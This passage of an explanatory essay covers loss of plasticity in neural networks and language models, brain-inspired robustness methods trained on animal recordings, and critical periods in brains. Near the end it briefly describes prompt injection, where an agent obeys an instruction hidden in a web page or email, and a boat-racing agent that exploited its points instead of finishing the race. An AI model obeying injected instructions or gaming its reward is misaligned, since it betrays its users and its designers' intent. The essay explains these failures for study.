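In another experiment, a network started with five categories from CIFAR-100 and gained five more at a time. Up to 40 categories, it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same images, so its earlier learning was helping. By 100 categories, its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch. Forgetting could not explain why it fell behind, because it had kept training on its old categories.

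The most dramatic failure was in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error. A simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, had to walk forwards while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million time steps. A standard learning method did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Even with constant friction, the ant improved for only about 3 million steps, and after 20 million it failed on every attempt. It had forgotten how to walk well and could not relearn. Researchers usually stop such experiments after about 3 million steps, which may be why few had noticed the decline.

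### What changes inside the network

The only thing that differs between an experienced network and a new one is the weights. Dohare and colleagues looked for changes in networks that had learned to read handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in 800 different ways. They found three:

- **Dormant units.** Most of these units output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. Suppose a large update leaves a unit with weights of −0.2 and −0.1. Pixel values are never negative, so the unit now outputs zero for every image. Its gradient is also zero, so training cannot revive it. Up to 25% of units had died by the end.
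- **Large weights.** The average size of the weights kept growing, which tends to slow gradient descent.
- **Redundant units.** The units' responses became more alike, which leaves fewer distinct features for a new task to build on.

The researchers measured redundancy with the effective rank,

erank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of a layer's activity that lies along its i-th independent direction. If four directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97% and the others 1% each, it is about 1.2, so the layer does little more than a single unit could.

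These changes do not fully explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout at a typical rate made the loss worse, even though all three measures stayed about the same as in ordinary training.

### Replacing idle units

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, trains the network as usual but adds a few operations after each update:

1. It scores every hidden unit by the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights that total 2 scores 1, while one with an output of 0.1 and a total of 0.2 scores 0.02. A running average smooths the scores.
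2. It sets aside units that are too new to judge. In the image experiments, a unit was safe for its first 100 or 1,000 updates.
3. It works out how many of the remaining units to replace. With 512 units and a replacement rate of 0.00001, this comes to about one unit every 200 updates.
4. It gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The new unit therefore can't disturb the network's answers until training finds a use for it. It also starts with a score of zero, which is why it needs protection at first.

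The main alternatives also keep weights small. L2 regularisation adds a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero. Shrink and perturb does the same and adds a little random noise to all the weights.

| Method | Pairs of ImageNet categories | Shuffled digits | Ant with changing friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Falls to about the level of a linear network | Declines steadily | Collapses |
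| L2 regularisation | Still improving after thousands of tasks | Declines less | Largely keeps learning |
| Shrink and perturb | Keeps learning | Almost no decline | Not much better than L2 |
| Continual backpropagation | Best result | No decline | Largely keeps learning, with light L2 |

L2 regularisation and shrink and perturb worked only within a narrow range of settings. In the walking tasks, L2 had to be so strong that the robots learned only mediocre movement. Continual backpropagation also kept the benefit of earlier learning. On the 5,000th pair of categories, it reached its best accuracy after ten passes through the images, while a completely reinitialised network needed about 125. But continual backpropagation does nothing to prevent forgetting, because it scores units only by their use in the current task.

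Dohare and colleagues conclude that loss of plasticity is not intrinsic to deep learning, since a small addition to gradient descent can prevent it. They also argue that gradient descent needs a continuing source of randomness to maintain plasticity. Their evidence for this second claim is less consistent, because L2 regularisation, which contains no randomness, was enough to preserve plasticity on the pairs of ImageNet categories.

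### Does the world have to change abruptly?

Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, argue that abrupt changes of task make artificial networks look worse than they would in realistic conditions, where change is usually gradual. They gave images of digits random labels and drew new labels for each task. When the labels changed abruptly, a small network's accuracy on its training images fell from 100% to the level of guessing within 50 tasks. When the labels changed in 50 small steps instead, accuracy stayed nearly perfect.

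Halfway through each gradual change, the target for every image was an equal chance of each label. This may have partly reset the network by making it unlearn the old labels. But gradually replacing old examples with new ones also worked in tasks with text, and that method has no such halfway point.

But abrupt changes are only part of the cause. The simulated ant lost its ability to learn even on a floor that never changed. Dohare's team also tested very small networks on a problem in which one part of the input changed at a time, and their errors still rose over the long run. The comparison with people therefore exaggerates a real weakness in the networks.

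### Large pretrained models

Language models matter most in practice, but they are expensive to test over many tasks. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. They cycled each model repeatedly through eight languages, training it on 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in one language before moving to the next. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese to measure how quickly its errors fell, then discarded the copy.

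At first, practice in other languages helped most models with Vietnamese. Eventually all the models began to learn it less efficiently, the two smallest after one cycle and the model with 83 million weights after seven. The changes were small. In the largest model, the measure of error fell by only about 1.5% before it began to rise.

A formula fitted to the results predicts when the decline begins:

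T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

P is the number of weights and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. With the researchers' unrounded exponent of 0.8269, the formula puts the start of the decline at 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with a billion weights, and at about 10 trillion tokens for one with 8 billion. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so some released models may already be past that point. But this extends the formula to a model 25 times larger than any the researchers tested, and the formula doesn't predict how severe the decline becomes.

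Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages. The model with 27 million weights took 475 billion tokens of the mixture to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been at its first test, and 320 billion tokens when the languages alternated.

Evidence from larger models is harder to interpret because it mixes lost plasticity with forgetting. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion weights, after 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After further training to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower on following instructions and 2% lower on science questions. Models with 7 billion weights showed no such effect up to 3 trillion tokens.

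The lower score on following instructions suggests that the model learned the new task less well. But Springer and colleagues also found that the same amount of random noise in a model's weights did more harm the longer the model had trained. When they trained OLMo-1B to handle images, the versions with more pretraining learned the new task better but forgot more of their old abilities.

A few rounds of further training probably do little damage to a network's ability to learn. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen model with half a billion weights on mathematics, then programming, then general questions, and found the later tasks only slightly harder to fit. Dohare's team also expected networks to lose little of this ability over so few tasks.

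Keeping weights small seems to help language models too. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, in models with up to 4 billion weights. In models pretrained on 20 tokens per weight, a setting of 1.0, rather than the usual 0.1, gave the best results on reasoning tasks after further training. In a model pretrained on 140 tokens per weight, 0.3 was best. The 0.1 setting had given lower error before the further training, so a developer choosing by pretraining error would have picked the model that learned less well afterwards.

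The case for replacing units is weaker in transformers, the self-attention networks behind most language models. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers that Never Stop Learning*, trained an image-recognition transformer on 200 tasks. Its average accuracy was 59%, 14.9% below that of a network reinitialised before every task. Continual backpropagation barely helped in any of five configurations, while a method that regulates the size of each update helped considerably. In Liu and Mou's text tasks, a related method that resets inactive units also did poorly, but shrink and perturb worked well.

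One reason may be that dormant units are not always the problem. In the language experiment, the model with 12 million weights lost the most plasticity, yet its share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle while its learning kept getting worse. Replacing units suited Dohare's networks well because many of their units were dead.

### Turnover in the brain

Brains also replace some of their connections. Dendritic spines appear and disappear throughout life, and estimates of the share an adult mouse replaces in a month range from a few percent to about half, depending on the brain area and the method. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven et al., 2025) compares this turnover with continual backpropagation, because both return parts of the network to something like their starting state.

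Continual backpropagation resembles the brain only loosely, because it replaces whole units, while the brain mostly replaces single connections. Dohare's team traces the method to engineering ideas about generating and testing features, which go back to 1959, and not to studies of spines. The method also protects a new unit until it has had time to prove useful, whereas Etter describes new, thin spines as unstable and the larger, mushroom-shaped ones as unlikely to disappear.

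The brain's stable spines matter because random turnover would destroy memories. If 5% of all synapses were replaced at random every month, only 0.2% of the originals would be left after ten years. Van der Veldt and colleagues also argue that turnover without any other plasticity would cause forgetting. They suggest that engineers could combine artificial turnover with replay to keep a network stable and able to learn, but they did not test this.

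Whole new neurons would be a closer match to new artificial units. Adult mice and rats grow them in the hippocampus, but the evidence in adult humans is disputed. Some teams have found cells with the chemical markers of young neurons in the adult human hippocampus, while others using similar methods have found almost none. The markers can break down after death and appear in other kinds of cell. Even the higher estimates are for small parts of the brain, so new neurons could not keep the whole cortex plastic.

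Brains also adjust their own readiness to change, which neuroscientists call metaplasticity. In an influential model from 1982, the BCM rule, a synapse changes by

Δw = η x y (y − θ)

where x is the input, y is the cell's activity, η sets the speed, and θ is a threshold that rises and falls with the cell's recent activity. Suppose x is 1 and y is 2. If the cell has been quiet and θ is 1, the synapse strengthens by 2η. If the cell has been busy and θ is 3, the same activity weakens it by 2η. A quiet cell therefore becomes easier to recruit, as long as it still responds a little. A dead artificial unit gets no such help, because nothing in ordinary gradient descent responds to its silence.

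Homeostatic scaling may help in a similar way by making quiet cells more responsive. These mechanisms plausibly keep brains able to learn, but proving that they do would take an experiment that blocks one of them and tests new learning over a long period.

### When brains lose the ability

Brains do lose some of their ability to learn. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of young kittens for several weeks. When they reopened the eye, most cells in the visual cortex no longer responded to it. Closing an adult cat's eye for much longer had little effect. The kittens were in a critical period, a stage of development when experience shapes a circuit far more than it can later.

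People have a similar period. A child whose eyes are misaligned, or who sees clearly with only one eye, may develop amblyopia, in which the brain comes to ignore signals from the weaker eye. Covering the stronger eye can restore much of the lost vision, but it works best in early childhood. Adults can improve with training, though usually by less. Some adults who lose the sight of their good eye regain vision in the weak one, so the brain keeps some ability to change.

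The ability to learn languages declines more mildly with age. Adults can learn a language at any age and often progress faster than young children at first, but few end up with the accent and grammatical intuition of a native speaker. Their first language could be interfering, much as old tasks interfere with new ones in an artificial network. But deaf people who had little access to any language as children and learned a sign language later tend to have more lasting difficulty with its grammar than people who learn it as a second language.

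The artificial networks learned badly after too much training, whereas these late learners seem to have had too little at the right age. Older adults also usually learn new material more slowly, and van der Veldt and colleagues report that synapses turn over less and become less plastic with age.

The contrast between brains that stay plastic and artificial networks that stop learning is too simple. A healthy adult can still learn new faces, facts and skills after decades of experience, while Dohare's ordinary networks did not stay as able to learn, even on much narrower tasks. But nobody has tested brains and networks in comparable ways. An experimenter can compare an old network with a new copy, but there is no adult brain without earlier experience to use as a comparison, and age changes the brain even without more learning.

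### Is closing a critical period a defect?

The brain seems to have specific mechanisms for closing critical periods. As a circuit matures, a mesh of proteins and sugars called a perineuronal net forms around some of its inhibitory cells. When researchers dissolved these nets in the visual cortex of adult rats, closing one eye shifted the responses of cells there, as it does in young animals. This suggests that the adult cortex could still change, but something had been preventing it.

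Some evidence also suggests that this protects what the animal has learned. When researchers dissolved the nets in the amygdala of adult mice before teaching the mice to fear a sound, later training could erase the fear. In normal adults, the fear tends to return after such training. Experience also affects when the period ends. Kittens raised in the dark remain sensitive for longer, as we would expect if the brain needs useful input before it stabilizes a circuit.

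The protection also preserves bad outcomes. A child with untreated amblyopia, for example, keeps a visual system adapted to one eye.

The closest counterpart in a machine is freezing the weights, which a developer can undo at once. Loss of plasticity is different because it remains when training resumes. Freezing part of a network can also help the rest learn. When Sun and colleagues froze the first 11 of their transformer's 12 blocks, it learned the series of tasks better than when all the blocks could change. They suggest that the frozen blocks gave the last one stable features. Early visual areas that stabilize in childhood might do the same for the parts of an adult brain that are still learning.

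## What should designers of learning systems copy from the brain?

Engineers can use the brain in several ways. They can copy a mechanism, such as the noisy nerve cells in VOneNet. They can train a network to match recordings from a brain, without knowing which mechanism produced them. Or they can aim for the same function by any means that works, such as adversarial training.

Copying a mechanism requires knowing which details matter, and researchers have often guessed wrong. For example, a front end built from wavelets and ordinary noise outperformed VOneNet's. Etter describes a long history of failed attempts to bring principles from neuroscience into artificial networks, and suggests that they often failed because we don't understand the brain well enough. That may be true, but it makes the approach hard to judge, because any failure could mean that researchers copied the wrong detail.

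Even a feature copied successfully from the brain may offer no advantage. Most nerve cells either excite or inhibit the cells they connect to, whereas an artificial unit can do both. Etter reports that networks that follow the biological rule can learn as efficiently as ordinary ones if inhibition centres and standardises the excitatory signals. Layer normalisation already does much the same job without separate cell types.

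### Training on recordings from mice

Training a network to match brain recordings avoids having to choose which details of the brain to copy. In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) showed mice 5,100 greyscale photographs and recorded about 8,000 cells at a time in the visual cortex. The responses to a photograph varied from one showing to the next, so the researchers trained a model to predict them and used its noise-free predictions in place of the recorded responses.

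They then calculated how similar the predicted responses were for each pair of photographs, on a scale from −1 to 1. An artificial network learned to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 images while also matching these similarities. For each pair, it minimised

L = L_task + α [arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_mouse)]²

L_task is the classification error, S is the similarity of the two responses, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The arctanh function stretches the ends of the scale, so the penalty for a mismatch between 0.8 and 0.9 is about 14 times as large as for one between 0 and 0.1.

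Under the heaviest random noise, this network classified about 50% of images correctly, compared with about 20% for an ordinary one. Li and colleagues also searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled each network. The table gives its median size over 1,000 images, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. One control used shuffled similarities, and another used similarities from VGG19, an artificial network.

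| Similarities the network had to match | Smallest fooling change, L-infinity | Smallest fooling change, L2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Shuffled | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| From VGG19 | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| From mice | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The shuffled similarities alone produced about half the improvement. Even with the mouse data, a typical attack succeeded with a change of less than one brightness step out of 255. The adversarially trained network that Li's team cited for comparison withstood changes of about seven steps.

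Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, asked whether the mouse data were necessary. They found that the similarities from the mouse data had a correlation of 0.83 with those from a simple comparison of the images' pixels. So they used pixel similarity instead, setting the target to 1 for pairs of images with a pixel similarity above 0.8, to −1 for pairs below −0.8, and to 0 for all others.

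Networks trained this way and networks trained on mouse data did about equally well against random noise, perturbations computed on another network, and the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predictions. Both failed against another attack, SimBA. The pixel method mainly protected against fine-grained changes, and other researchers had found that mouse data also made networks rely more on coarse patterns.

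Mouse recordings have therefore not passed the substitute test so far. But Attias and colleagues used no white-box attacks, and they normally ran the Boundary Attack for only 50 steps, though they ran it for 10,000 when analysing the perturbations. A short search can stop far from the smallest change that would fool a network, so a stronger attack might show a difference between the two methods.

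### Training on recordings from monkeys

Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, recorded 458 cells in the primary visual cortex of two monkeys. They used a model of these cells to predict responses to 100,000 small training photographs. They then trained a network to classify the photographs and reproduce the predicted responses at the same time, with both tasks sharing its early layers. None of the training images were distorted.

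The researchers scored robustness by dividing the network's accuracy on each of 14 common corruptions by an ordinary network's and averaging the results. The score was 118% with predicted responses, 109% with the recorded ones and 98% with shuffled predictions. If the ordinary network got 20% of images right, a score of 118% would mean 23.6%. The network improved on nine of the corruptions, but not on average across weather effects such as fog. Its accuracy on clean images fell from 49.3% to 46.3%.

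An unrelated second task did not help in the shuffled control, so the gain depends on matching each image to the right response. The control leaves open whether a monkey is the best source of those responses. Safarani and colleagues also trained an artificial network on distorted images, fitted it to predict the monkeys' cells and used its predictions as the target for a new network. The new network was trained only on clean images, yet it came close to the first network's robustness on most corruptions. Robustness can therefore pass from one system to another through such responses, even when the first system got it from ordinary training.

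In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) adjusted a trained network so that its late layers responded more like neurons recorded in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex (IT), while keeping its ability to recognise objects. Versions with more IT-like responses tended to make more human-like errors and resist attacks better. The attacks were weak, changing each pixel by at most a quarter of a brightness step.

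These gains carried over to images with different visual statistics, but not to kinds of object missing from the IT training data. This seriously limits the method, because engineers would need new recordings for every kind of object they wanted the network to recognize more robustly. Adversarial training also needs examples, but a computer can generate them.

Robustness may also cause resemblance to the brain, rather than result from it. Adversarial training, which uses no brain data, makes networks better at controlling IT cells, a result that Prince (2025) repeated in a second monkey. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, a broader comparison from 2025, found that only some measures of similarity to people and brains correlate with resistance to attack. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (2024) found that training networks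 with recordings from the human scalp produced limited but consistent gains in robustness.

Li's and Safarani's teams both relied on models of the brain. In *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models*, McNeal, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025) found that small perturbations easily disrupt such models, so a network trained to copy one could inherit its errors on altered images. Recording the brain's responses to attacked images, as Guo and colleagues did in monkeys, might help. But the IT sites in that experiment were slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks, so even a perfect copy of single sites might not improve on adversarial training.

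### The argument over neuroscience and safety

Mineault and colleagues argue more broadly in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* that understanding the brain might show engineers how to build safer machines. Humans are the only known example of general intelligence, and they usually cope with unfamiliar situations, explore safely and cooperate. Their proposals include imitating the brain's sensory systems, fine-tuning AI on brain data and working out which objectives the brain pursues.

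They also recommend using the methods of neuroscience to interpret artificial networks. This part of the case depends least on brains being robust, because a researcher can measure what a unit responds to, switch it off and observe the effect whether or not the network resembles a brain.

Imitating people is a less certain way to make machines safe. People behave well partly because they work slowly, cannot copy themselves and live among others who can stop them. A machine with a human-like mind but without those limits might be much less safe. Research that makes machines learn more like people could also make them more capable before anyone knows how to control them.

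The opposing case, made by Richard Sutton in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, is that general methods overtake hand-built detail as computers get faster. Sutton points to chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where building in human knowledge helped at first, but search and learning with more computation eventually did better. Mumuni and Mumuni (2024) are sympathetic to brain-inspired methods, but conclude in *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* that these methods still lag far behind conventional deep learning in overall accuracy.

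Some evidence on robustness also supports Sutton. The Serre Lab found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to withstand larger adversarial perturbations, with a rank correlation of 0.70. The perturbations that fooled the more accurate networks were also less aligned with human perception. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) reports that more accurate networks have become worse at modelling IT, which fits the comparison by Qian and colleagues.

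General methods such as training on more data have largely closed the gap on common corruptions but not on adversarial perturbations. The evidence on brain-inspired methods is also incomplete. *How Can Neuroscience Help Us Build More Robust Deep Neural Networks?*, a 2023 conference talk, points out that researchers have hardly tested the robustness of many promising networks with biological features.

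For now, designers have better reasons to copy the brain's abilities than its mechanisms. Engineers can use neuroscience to identify a useful ability, such as learning for decades without losing old skills, and then look for the simplest method that provides it. Continual backpropagation, for example, keeps a network able to learn without imitating synapses in detail.

### How to test a brain-inspired component

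A designer with a new component should first specify the failure it is meant to prevent and the size of the disturbance. The component then needs to pass several tests:

1. Give the ordinary network the same computation and data. Li's method roughly doubled the training time and used 5,000 extra photographs, so a fair baseline would get both. Tune both networks equally carefully, and repeat the training with several random starting points.
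2. Attack the complete system with knowledge of how the component works. Average the gradients if it contains noise, and try several surrogate gradients if it makes all-or-nothing decisions. Report the lowest accuracy that any attack achieves, along with accuracy on clean inputs.
3. Remove each part in turn and retrain. Switching a part off in a finished network is not enough, because the other parts have learned to rely on it.
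4. Replace the biological part with the best simple alternative, such as ordinary noise, pixel similarities or stored examples. If the alternative works as well, the biological detail is unnecessary.
5. Repeat the comparison at three or more network sizes. If a gain of 10 percentage points halves each time the network becomes ten times larger, it will be only about 0.6 points after four such increases.

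For problems of memory or learning, the designer should test the system on a long series of tasks instead of an attack, and measure its performance on new skills as well as old ones.

The foveated network that Akkaya and colleagues proposed in 2026 is a good candidate for these tests. It combines several scales and skips some patches of the image. It needed less arithmetic than an ordinary network and did better on average across 12 attacks.

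The first test would compare the brain-inspired network with an ordinary network that does the same amount of arithmetic, perhaps one with fewer layers, because doing less arithmetic could be useful even if the brain-inspired network is no more robust.

The attack should then target the choice of patches. A small change that makes the network skip the patches showing a dog might cause an error without making the dog look like a cat. The attacker should try gradient-free searches as well as surrogate gradients. The average across attacks is a poor measure, because a defence that gained 50 points on 11 weak attacks and nothing on the strongest would still show an average gain of about 46.

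To find out whether patch selection or the mixture of scales helps, the designers could retrain the network with every patch at the same mixture of scales, then with selected patches at only one scale. They could also replace the selection method, keeping the same number of patches but choosing them at random or by highest contrast. If random selection protects the network just as well, the benefit comes from leaving patches out rather than from imitating the eye. They should also test larger networks and more detailed photographs, where selecting patches saves more computation.

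Passing all of these tests would justify using the component for image recognition. It would be little evidence about whether human eye movements protect people, because testing that requires an experiment on people.

### From image classifiers to agents

Most of the evidence on altered inputs comes from vision, and much of it from small networks. The most consequential systems of 2026, however, are language models and agents, which use language models to carry out a series of actions such as browsing the web or running programs. Researchers have tested some lessons about forgetting and damage directly on language models and found that they hold, but lessons about altered inputs are harder to transfer.

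An image can change by one brightness step without changing what it shows. Text has no equally simple measure of how large a change is. Removing the word "not" can reverse an instruction, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave its meaning intact. A matched test of people and language models would therefore need changes that careful readers agree do not affect the right answer.

AI agents also face attacks that have little to do with small changes to their input. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or email. The agent may read every word correctly but obey the instruction as if it came from the user. People make a similar mistake when they follow instructions in a fraudulent email, so the right comparison with humans is a test of how easily each is deceived.

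Small error rates also matter more over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct mistakes, it completes a 100-step task without an error only 37% of the time. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes could do much better with the same error rate. Testing single answers doesn't measure how errors accumulate or whether the agent can recover from them.

Brain recordings are also scarce for language. Someone who listens to speech in a scanner for 100 hours, at 150 words a minute, hears 900,000 words, while Llama-3-8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Recordings might still help by showing which sentences evoke similar brain activity, as Li's method did with pictures. But results from small image classifiers probably don't predict how well this would work in a large language model.

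### When the objective is wrong

A system can perceive its surroundings accurately, remember everything it has learned and still do harm because it pursues the wrong objective. In a 2016 OpenAI experiment, a program learned to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing into other boats and never finishing the race. The points were a poor measure of what the designers wanted, so better vision would only have helped the program hit more targets.

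Brains have a similar weakness. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to stimulate certain parts of their own brains. Drugs such as cocaine also act on the brain's reward system, by slowing the removal of dopamine from around synapses. Many people with an addiction continue to take a drug even though they know it is harming them and want to stop.

One theory of addiction treats it as an error in learning. Etter notes the proposal that dopamine signals the difference between expected and actual reward. In a simple version, the brain updates the expected value V of an action by

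V ← V + ηδ, with δ = r − V

where r is the reward and η is the speed of learning. If r is 1, V rises towards 1 and learning stops. In 2004, David Redish proposed that a drug adds an amount D to the dopamine signal that no expectation can cancel, which in this version gives

δ = max(r − V + D, D)

If D is 0.5 and η is 0.1, V rises by at least 0.05 with every dose, so it never levels off. A later experiment with cocaine in rats contradicted one prediction of this model, and addiction also involves habits, stress and withdrawal. But the model shows how a learning system can work as designed and still come to overvalue something.

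Working out the brain's objectives, as Mineault and colleagues suggest, could help engineers understand where human cooperation and restraint come from. Copying those objectives would not be enough to make an agent safe, because people with the same basic reward system can become addicted, cheat or harm others. Designers would still have to test whether an agent exploits its reward when it can, and be able to stop it.
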